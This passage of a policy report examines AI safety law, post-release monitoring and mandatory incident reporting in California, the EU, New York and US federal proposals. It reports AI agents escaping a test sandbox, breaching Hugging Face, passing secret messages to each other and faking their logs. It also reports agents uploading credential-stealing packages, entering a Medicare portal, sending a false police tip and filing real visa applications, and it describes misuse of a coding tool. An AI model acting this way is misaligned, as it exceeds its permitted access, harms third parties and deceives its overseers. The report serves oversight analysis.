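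OpenAI denied it. The company said its framework was ambiguously worded, Fortune reported that February. According to OpenAI, it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and its indirect tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the lack of an announced case would not show that the office had accepted OpenAI's explanation.

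The dispute was about how to interpret a sentence that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. Without a public framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare the release with. But when the text is unclear, the company that wrote it can offer the interpretation that suits it, and a court would have to decide what a voluntary policy meant before deciding whether the company had broken the law. More precise frameworks would help, but SB 53 gives developers little reason to write them.

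Some people now want the law to specify part of what safety frameworks contain. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and use, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These proposals will need legislation. OpenAI has also asked for a stricter SB 53. It supports a duty to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A developer could not satisfy such a duty just by describing its approach.

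### What disclosure laws have changed elsewhere

Wiener said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had been in force for little more than a month. Older disclosure laws have a longer record, with mixed results.

The Toxics Release Inventory is probably the most encouraging example. A 1986 federal law requires American factories to report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they release, but it does not limit the amounts. Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, according to the Environmental Protection Agency.

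There is evidence that publicity was part of the reason. James Hamilton's "Pollution as News" (1995) found that companies in the first public data release, in June 1989, lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Konar and Cohen's "Information as Regulation" (1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

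But other environmental rules were becoming stricter in the same years, and some of the reported improvement was not real. A factory stopped reporting a chemical once its use fell below a threshold, even if it still released some. Lori Bennear calculated in 2008 that this could account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared companies' reports with air monitor readings and found that large reported reductions did not always match the measured concentrations. False or mistaken reports would be harder to catch in AI, because hardly anyone outside the company can take equivalent measurements.

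The record of restaurant hygiene grades is weaker than their reputation. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers paid attention to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent. Their study became a standard argument for disclosure.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reexamined the health result in 2019 with better data and found that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterward even without them. Neighboring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. Higher inspection scores are less convincing evidence on their own, because an inspector may become more lenient when a low grade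 would drive customers away.

Even the favorable findings came from settings with advantages that AI frameworks mostly lack. Investors could compare factories' emissions in pounds, and diners could compare restaurants' letter grades. Each AI developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, so when one company's model looks more dangerous than another's, a reader cannot easily tell whether it is or whether the company described it more frankly. Developers also largely inspect themselves, whereas public officials inspect restaurants. Customers may not respond to the information, since much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product.

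Voluntary openness has not made up for this. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers added companies and changed some questions, which may explain part of the fall. They collected the scores before SB 53 took effect, so the index is evidence of what companies do without a mandate.

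SB 53 would close only some of the gaps that the index found. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training computation and how people use their models after release. The law does not require transparency reports to cover any of these. A developer does not even have to publish how many operations it used to train a model, although that number determines whether the law covers the model.

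### Frameworks for a different kind of system

The duty to publish would apply to a different kind of AI system better than much of what companies now publish would. Any organization can explain how it looks for danger, whether or not it builds language models. Most of California's ten subjects would still make sense, although the one on protecting "model weights" assumes that the system has weights.

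The trigger is less durable, and the small efficient lab would never have to write a framework under the state laws. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh offer an alternative, defining frontier AI by its capabilities rather than by a fixed amount of computation. But they still assume that the core of such a system is typically a foundation model.

Many of the tests and safeguards in these frameworks depend on how current models are built. In its February 2025 framework, for example, Google DeepMind proposed to guard against deception by automatically monitoring a model's written reasoning, but acknowledged that this might stop being enough once models could reason in ways the monitor would miss. The unreadable system would have this problem from the start. Its developer could meet its duty to disclose under SB 53 by honestly publishing that it had no reliable test for deception. That admission would be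 useful to regulators, but the law would not make the developer wait for a better test.

The continual learner's developer would have to publish a second report only after a substantial modification, and SB 53 lets the developer describe in its framework how it decides what counts as substantial. It could define this by changes in ability, which would suit a system that keeps learning, or by new version numbers, which would not. The developer must also send the state regular summaries whether or not it releases anything, but these cover only use inside the company.

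The local system's developer could publish an excellent framework and still lose control of the safeguards in it. Filters that run on a company's servers don't protect copies on other people's computers, and users can remove protections from downloaded weights. An Illinois auditor might confirm that the developer kept every promise up to release, while thousands of altered copies ran without the safeguards.

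## Monitoring AI systems after release

A safety framework sets out what a developer expects of a system before its public release, while post-market monitoring produces evidence about what happens once millions of people try things that the testers did not. Under the AI Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, providers (the companies that put a system on the market) collect and review experience from its use to find out whether they need to correct something immediately.

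### From a signal to a correction

Monitoring is a loop of four steps. The developer collects data on how the system performs and what people do with it. The developer then looks for signs of a problem, such as a burst of complaints or an odd pattern in the logs, and judges whether the system caused it. If so, the developer corrects the system, restricts its use or withdraws it, then checks the data again to see whether the remedy worked.

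On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model flattered them and praised bad ideas, and on April 28 the company began restoring the previous version. In an account published that May, OpenAI said that its tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users' complaints exposed the problem, but their feedback may also have contributed to it. OpenAI thought that one cause might be a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings, since people tend to approve of flattery.

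The cause was fairly easy to find in that case because the trouble began right after an update. It is much harder to find when the harm also happens without AI, as fraud and wrong diagnoses do, and investigators then need good records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says these should show how people interacted with the system, what an AI agent did and with what permissions, and which design changes the company had approved. The paper warns that the memory systems of current agents may not preserve enough of this to reconstruct an incident.

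Investigators also need to know how much people use the system. Reported incidents might rise because each use has become more dangerous, because people use the system more, or because journalists have become more interested. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report both collisions and miles driven, which together give a collision rate. They compared the official figures with 75 incidents from a public database that relies on media reports, which appeared in the database an average of 170 days after the event. Even after correcting for delay and mileage, they found that statistical models alone could not reliably show what stage a risk had reached. They recommend that panels of experts make that judgment with the models' help. For most other kinds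 of AI, nobody outside the developer has a comparable measure of use.

### What European law requires

Article 72 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include systems used in hiring, education or law enforcement, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The current text, given in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider uses this data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. Where relevant, it must also analyze how the system interacts with other AI systems. The data can come from the organizations that use the system, although police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data.

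The provider must write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. Legislators wanted to let providers fit monitoring to their own organizations, but officials will find it harder to compare plans that differ between companies.

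The Omnibus also delayed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

It is less clear whether the monitoring duty was also postponed. Article 72, which sets out this duty, is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not change that chapter's starting date of August 2, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, therefore treats monitoring as already compulsory for AI in many regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for the closely related duty to report serious incidents. The earlier date follows the wording more closely, but the later dates make more practical sense because a provider can hardly check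 a system against requirements that do not yet apply.

Many older systems will remain exempt for longer. If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the new rules begin, the rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. According to the Omnibus's introductory text, the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030.

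Article 72 does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk, but companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice agree to gather information after release on whether these models' risks are still acceptable. The Code suggests methods such as anonymous reporting channels, payments to people who find flaws, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware. Signatories also agree to give independent evaluators free access to their models, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe. If new evidence undermines the safety case in a model report, the company must update the report. For its most capable models, it generally has to do so at least every six months.

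Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a company builds a hiring tool on another developer's language model, the toolmaker has to monitor the tool under Article 72, while the developer monitors the model under the Code. The toolmaker might notice that the tool rejects qualified applicants, and the developer might notice the same fault in several unrelated products, but neither would know the full extent of the problem unless they shared data.

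California's SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 72. A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but the law does not require it to collect any particular data from users.

### What developers monitor in practice

Developers that run models on their own servers usually monitor them in layers, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Fast classifiers screen requests and answers in real time. Slower, more thorough programs examine what the classifiers flag, and other programs periodically search stored logs for patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

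Patterns across requests matter because a patient attacker can make each request look harmless. In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. The hackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations and broke into a few of them before Anthropic stopped the campaign. They divided the work into small tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities.

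Published policies vary a lot, as Sidhu and colleagues found when they examined the safety frameworks of eleven developers in 2026. Eight clearly described programs that pay outsiders for finding flaws, seven described monitoring of users, and six described monitoring of outputs. Only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, mentioned ways to trace what happens to a model or its output downstream. Meta's framework did not clearly describe any of these monitoring practices. A company may do more than it publishes, so these numbers are better evidence of what developers are willing to promise than of what they do.

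Automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those were operational failures, and the share could be quite different for dangerous misuse. More sensitive monitors would catch more incidents but also raise more false alarms, and staff used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one. Keeping more logs would help investigators but expose more of users' private conversations. Even if a company removes names from the logs, an attacker can sometimes identify the users.

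### How much a clean record proves

Monitoring can provide far more evidence about rare harms than tests before release. Suppose that a harm has the same small probability p in every use and that the uses are independent. The chance of n uses without the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. So if the harm has not occurred in n uses, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

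A developer that runs 3,000 tests without a failure has ruled out a failure rate above one in 1,000. To rule out a rate above one in 10 million, it would need about 30 million uses without a failure. Hardly any laboratory could run and check that many realistic tests, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would receive that many in under an hour. A harm that occurred once in 10 million requests would still happen about 100 times a day on such a service.

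The calculation holds only if the monitor detects every event. If it detects only one in ten, the developer needs 300 million uses with no detected event to establish the same bound. Some harms appear long after the conversation that contributed to them, or in places where the developer has no data. Abraham and colleagues call the first of their six stages of risk "no evidenced occurrence" because an empty record can also mean that harm occurred but nobody was able to detect it.

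For a clean record to predict future safety, the past uses must also be independent of each other and similar to future ones, and with AI they often aren't. Once somebody posts a way around a model's safeguards online, thousands of people may copy it the next day, and the previous month's clean record would not have helped anyone predict this.

### When the first event is the catastrophe

Monitoring reduces harm by letting a developer learn from early events and prevent later ones. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to ten people, for example, a correction can protect the next ten thousand. Monitoring is much less useful when the first event is catastrophic, such as one that kills a million people, because the developer learns of the danger too late to prevent most of the harm.

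The rule of three doesn't solve this problem, because a clean record is too little evidence that a harm that must never happen even once won't occur. After n uses without a catastrophe, the upper bound on the chance of one during the next m uses is roughly 3m/n. To bring that below 1 percent, n would have to be more than 300 times m. A developer whose system gets the same amount of use every year would therefore need more than 300 years without a catastrophe to show that the risk for the next year is below 1 percent. If use is growing, it would need even longer.

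The true risk may be far below this bound, but a clean record can't show that it is. Evidence would have to come from other sources, such as tests under extreme conditions, an understanding of how the system works, or records of near misses like those kept in other dangerous industries. Monitoring can contribute if a catastrophe has recognizable early stages. For example, a developer could look for failed attempts to get help with a biological weapon, or for an agent that tries to disable its own logging. This helps only if someone has thought of the right warning sign and it appears early enough to act on.

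### The precedent of medicines

Drug regulators have used a similar loop for decades. Most of the main trials behind US drug approvals involve fewer than 1,000 patients and last six months or less, so they can easily miss rare or slow harms. By the rule of three, a trial of 1,000 patients with no cases of liver failure rules out only a rate above three in 1,000.

In a 2017 JAMA study, Downing and co-authors measured how often important risks emerged after drugs were approved. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Of these, 71 (32 percent) had at least one safety event, defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new label warning of the most serious kind, or a public safety notice from the agency. Half of the first events came more than 4.2 years after approval.

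Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. The others were warnings and notices, so monitoring usually changed how doctors used a product that stayed on the market. The study counted official actions rather than injuries, so it shows that regulators kept learning after approval but doesn't measure how many patients were saved as a result.

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how action can lag behind evidence of harm. The FDA approved it in May 1999. A large trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib than among those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck argued that naproxen might have protected the heart. The company withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it about doubled the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Graham and colleagues estimated in the Lancet in 2005 that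 the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The data had shown a signal four years before the drug was withdrawn, and the delay came from a dispute over its cause. Heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers, so a doctor who saw a single case had little reason to blame the drug. Only a comparison group could show whether the drug was responsible. AI developers could often make such a comparison faster than drug companies, because they can give two groups of users different versions and follow both. But developers would also have to find out what happened to users after they closed the application, and hospitals and courts don't record which model a person used.

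A drug also stays the same while evidence about it accumulates, whereas developers often replace an AI model within a year or two. A harm that took 4.2 years to recognize might therefore be discovered after the model was no longer sold. Its replacement might have the same fault or a different one.

### Monitoring under a change of design

Article 72's trigger is durable because it depends on what people use a system for rather than how much computation went into it. If someone sold a hiring tool based on the small efficient lab's model, Article 72 would cover it, as it would a hiring tool based on any other model. But the lab's general chatbot would normally not be covered, because its model is below the EU's computing threshold.

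The duty to monitor suits AI systems that keep learning after release better than any test before release could. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider planned and documented them at the initial assessment. The provider therefore does not need a new assessment each time the system learns something, which makes monitoring the main way to find out whether the learning has stayed within the plan.

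The statistics become weaker, though, because the rule of three assumes a constant rate, and a system that changed in May may have a different rate in June. Clean uses by one copy are also weak evidence about another copy that has learned different things. The developer could base its estimate on recent uses only, or run the same tests on a sample of copies every week and investigate any whose results drift. Either method would leave it with fewer relevant observations than the total number of uses suggests.

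Developers who can't interpret a system's internal workings could still monitor its actions and their results, but relying on behavior alone may give them a false picture of the system. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reinforcement learning can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimize the problem.

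The loop fails almost completely for the local system, because its developer can neither observe nor correct the copies. This is already a problem with current designs. Matias and Zhang describe how University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer's server would have recorded such a worm's activity.

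Matias and Zhang want information about incidents to come from all the companies that distribute and use a model, not only from its developer. Sites that host models could count downloads and remove dangerous versions. Security firms could recognize attacks, and hospitals or banks could report unusual injuries or losses without knowing what kind of system caused them. NVIDIA puts watermarks in its models' output to help others trace it, but a user who can alter a model may be able to remove them. None of these measures would recall copies already in circulation, though they might help potential victims protect themselves.

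To enforce the rules, officials need the powers and staff to check what a provider's monitoring has found. The Omnibus allows the Commission's AI Office to demand access to the systems it supervises, order companies to keep relevant data, and impose daily penalties on those that refuse. National authorities will supervise many of the other high-risk systems. In the summer of 2026, only a few countries, including Ireland and Italy, had told the Commission whom to contact about this supervision, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

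Even well-staffed authorities would start late if the danger arose during training or internal use. The AI Act covers providers that place systems on the market or put them into service (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the monitoring duty in Article 72 does not apply to a system still in training.

The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and lasted from July 11 to 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report that August. Other developers then searched their records and found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang.

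Much of the technology for monitoring AI systems after release could also be used before release. In 2026, for example, OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use.

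## Mandatory incident reporting

A developer that finds a problem through monitoring may fix it and tell nobody. Legislators require incident reports so that an authority hears about the most serious cases, can check the fix and can warn others who face the same danger.

Incidents involving AI agents were an early test of these rules in 2026. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which agents took unauthorized actions during training or testing, and about half of them reached an outside party, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the co-founder of a security company. Several jurisdictions already required reports by then. But the research organization GovAI points out in its September 2026 brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, that the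 public learned of the incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government evaluators and developers' own announcements.

### From an event to a correction

Incident reporting makes people safer only if six steps are completed. Someone detects the event, classifies it under the legal definition and reports it. Investigators then find the cause, share what they learn, and check that the developer has fixed the fault.

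Detecting an incident can take longer than any legal deadline for reporting it. On July 18, 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and TechRadar reports that the company took 72 days to detect it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the police criticized the delay. Deadlines usually run from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its systems badly gets more time to report.

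Classification determines whether the later steps happen. If the developer's lawyers conclude that an event does not fit the definition, the authority may never hear of it and so cannot challenge their conclusion. After a report arrives, investigators depend on the developer's evidence, such as logs and saved copies of the model, and the developer may overwrite some of this evidence when it resumes work.

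### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU and California already require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, and New York will too from January 1, 2027.

| | EU: Article 55 and the Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is reportable | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Theft of or tampering with model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | The same as California |
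| Deadline | Act: "without undue delay". Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
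| Who may see the report | The authorities, which may share it with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements | The Attorney General, Governor, Legislature, federal government and appropriate state agencies. The public gets a yearly aggregate | The office, which publishes its own annual report |

The European deadlines in days come from the voluntary Code. The Code also calls for an update at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, have a separate reporting duty under Article 73 of the AI Act. Sidhu and colleagues list its binding deadlines: 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents.

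California's SB 53 requires very little information in an incident report. A developer must say when the incident happened, why it meets the legal definition, and whether it arose from internal use of the model, and must describe it briefly. LawAI points out that the law does not authorize the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

SB 53 also requires the office to accept reports from the public, according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny. A victim can therefore report an incident that the developer has not disclosed, but will rarely know what the model did or who was running it.

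European and Californian law share some gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither requires reports of near misses or has a way to escalate a case because its harm would be irreversible. Officials also cannot add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If an agent stole $50 from each of 100,000 people, the total would be $5 million, but no single theft would look serious.

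### Why California did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI internally tested how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other systems and confined them to an isolated environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models got out onto the internet, reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

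About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and around 700 of them joined the attack. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The breach falls outside most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and no one has reported any. The damage to Hugging Face was also far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

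The faked logs are a harder case, because SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. The statute excludes only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED says that the law excludes safety evaluations like OpenAI's, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion did not apply. Even then, the deception would have to show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which LawAI thinks no developer can judge with confidence. Careful companies might therefore have disagreed about whether they had to report the breach.

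A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is sensible for ordinary hacking, since a small office could not examine every attempt to steal a password. But the breach mattered more because OpenAI's controls failed than because of the damage it did, and SB 53 mostly measures incidents by damage. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon afterward, and none of them triggered the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

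Much of what outsiders know about the breach comes from an investigation that OpenAI chose to allow. OpenAI gave two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, access to material from June 26 through July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. Pho reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had responded. They could describe the agents' behavior in detail but could not say whether managers had ignored earlier warnings. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation.

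### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but LawAI doubts that the AI Act's wording clearly required it to. The duty to report relies on a definition of "serious incident" that legislators wrote for AI systems. The definition covers four kinds of harm, and only serious harm to property plausibly fits the breach. But "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

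The European Commission has tried to close the gap through guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does the same. One of the Commission's examples is "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure place, so breaches evidently include actions by a model as well as attacks on it. The Code covers incidents to which a model contributed "directly or indirectly". On this reading, the reporting duty covers a model's attack on another company.

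Neither document binds companies or courts. LawAI still favors the broad reading because reporting is meant to inform officials about systemic risks, and the EU's highest court considers a provision's purpose and context as well as its wording. The guidelines also matter in practice because only the Commission enforces the rules for these models. A company facing a fine could argue that legislators listed four harms and that officials cannot add a fifth.

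The breach probably fell under the Act because a released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was involved, as an earlier section explained. If so, a useful report also had to cover the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. If a future incident involves only agents from internal models, a company could argue that it has nothing to report, even if the victims are in Europe.

### RubyGems and the Australian Medicare portal

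In May 2026, OpenAI agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a public software registry, and some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI apparently did not report this to the AI Office. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of the reason, and worries that developers will interpret the duty narrowly when they can choose. This one case doesn't prove that OpenAI read the law differently in May than in July, but outsiders can't check how it decided.

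On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days later. The company had learned of the breach in August, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on privacy minor and said the agent did not appear to have obtained citizens' personal data.

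A deadline would have removed only part of this delay, because at least 44 of the 84 days had passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. If OpenAI found out on August 31, a 15-day deadline like California's would have run until September 15, so the notice would have been on time. The Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches would have expired by September 5. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the incident to the AI Office.

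Australia had no specific reporting requirement for AI incidents. Its government has accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider requiring developers to report such incidents by fixed deadlines.

### The federal plans in December 2026

The United States has no general federal requirement to disclose dangerous behavior by an AI model. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on leaks of personal data (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). A developer that discovers alarming behavior in a test may not have to disclose it under either kind of law.

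Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on June 25, 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough for the bill to cover. Developers of those models would have seven days from discovery to report events such as the theft of model weights, an attempt by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, or evidence that a model can speed up AI development by itself. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

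The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach if Commerce had designated the models involved, because evading oversight would count as a reportable incident even without any injury. Developers could send a first notice and add details later. Congress had not passed the bill by December.

A narrower Senate bill, S. 5601, would use government contracts instead. Large AI suppliers to the Pentagon would have to report within 72 hours anything that poses an acute national security risk. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on September 29, and it went to the Armed Services Committee, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security*.

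The White House has moved faster but with less legal force. In early October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live government website. The model was supposed to practice on a copy of the form, but searched for the real one when the copy failed to load. The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that reporting such incidents was a national security obligation for all AI companies. Its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

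The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing the reporting process. At a meeting on November 12, he described progress on national standards, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force has 120 days from October 4 to send the president its recommendations, which may include mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The deadline is therefore February 1, 2027.

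The most detailed federal document is a set of ten voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published on October 16. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Neither definition requires injury, so the Hugging Face breach is clearly a control incident. The visa applications look like one too, although they involved no hacking.

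If an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions, however, the agencies treat the resulting action as instructed, so it does not count as a control incident. This distinction helps investigators separate attacks from failures of control, but it may be hard to apply in the first days after an incident, when nobody yet knows why the agent acted.

The document covers most of the six steps. Developers should keep tamper-resistant logs and saved copies of the model. They should also search for similar agents that may have done the same, and replay the incident to confirm that new controls would have caught it. They should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised and, after meeting any legal duties, share information about incidents and near misses with the government. In early November, NIST was planning further guidance on reporting and evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST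 Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Proposals to repair the laws

Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 directs California's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services. These include a definition of "critical safety incident" that covers loss of control, as in the Hugging Face breach. LawAI has proposed amendments in response.

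LawAI's main proposal is to make certain events reportable whether or not they cause harm. Developers would have to report unauthorized access to unreleased weights, models getting around their developers' controls or carrying out cyberattacks by themselves, and damage to critical infrastructure. Investigators can usually establish whether such an event occurred, whereas "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a matter of opinion. The office could add categories by regulation. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they could no longer use ignorance as a defense.

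The office would also gain the power to compel records and testimony, direct a developer to answer specified questions, hire outside experts to examine the systems, and publish their findings. Developers would keep the evidence for five years.

GovAI largely agrees. It recommends covering near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and it wants independent investigations of the most serious events. It also asks for more reliable ways to identify whose agent did something. When Hugging Face found the intruders, it could see an automated attack but did not know that OpenAI had launched the agents. GovAI adds that authorities should require a plan for fixing the fault and follow up to make sure the developer carries it out.

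### What reporting costs

Wider definitions would bring in more reports, and an office that receives thousands of trivial ones may overlook the important one. This has been a problem with banks' reports of suspected money laundering. Előd Takáts's "A Theory of 'Crying Wolf'" (2011) shows that when the fines for failing to report are too high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are barely suspicious, and each report becomes less informative. He suggests lower fines and even a fee for each report.

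Over-reporting seems a small danger under SB 53, which defines incidents narrowly and caps penalties at $1 million. The danger would grow if legislators covered near misses, because an agent in security testing may probe its limits many times a day. LawAI's list of observable events would help limit over-reporting, but LawAI also wants developers to report anything they consider important to public safety. A company could report a great deal or nothing under that clause, depending on how nervous it is.

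An honest report may describe a weakness that attackers could use before anyone has repaired it, so some secrecy is necessary. The statutory text reproduced by Counsel Stack requires the Office of Emergency Services to leave trade secrets and anything that would endanger security out of its annual report. But according to LawAI, SB 53 does not let the office pass reports to other developers who may have the same weakness. LawAI proposes confidential alerts to those developers and anonymized findings for everyone else.

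A candid report can also be used against the company that writes it. It may show when engineers first noticed a fault and which safeguard failed, and Hoefer points out that this information would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. Jay Clayton, the head of the White House task force, has said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a task force that the Justice Department announced in November to coordinate its civil and criminal enforcement on AI.

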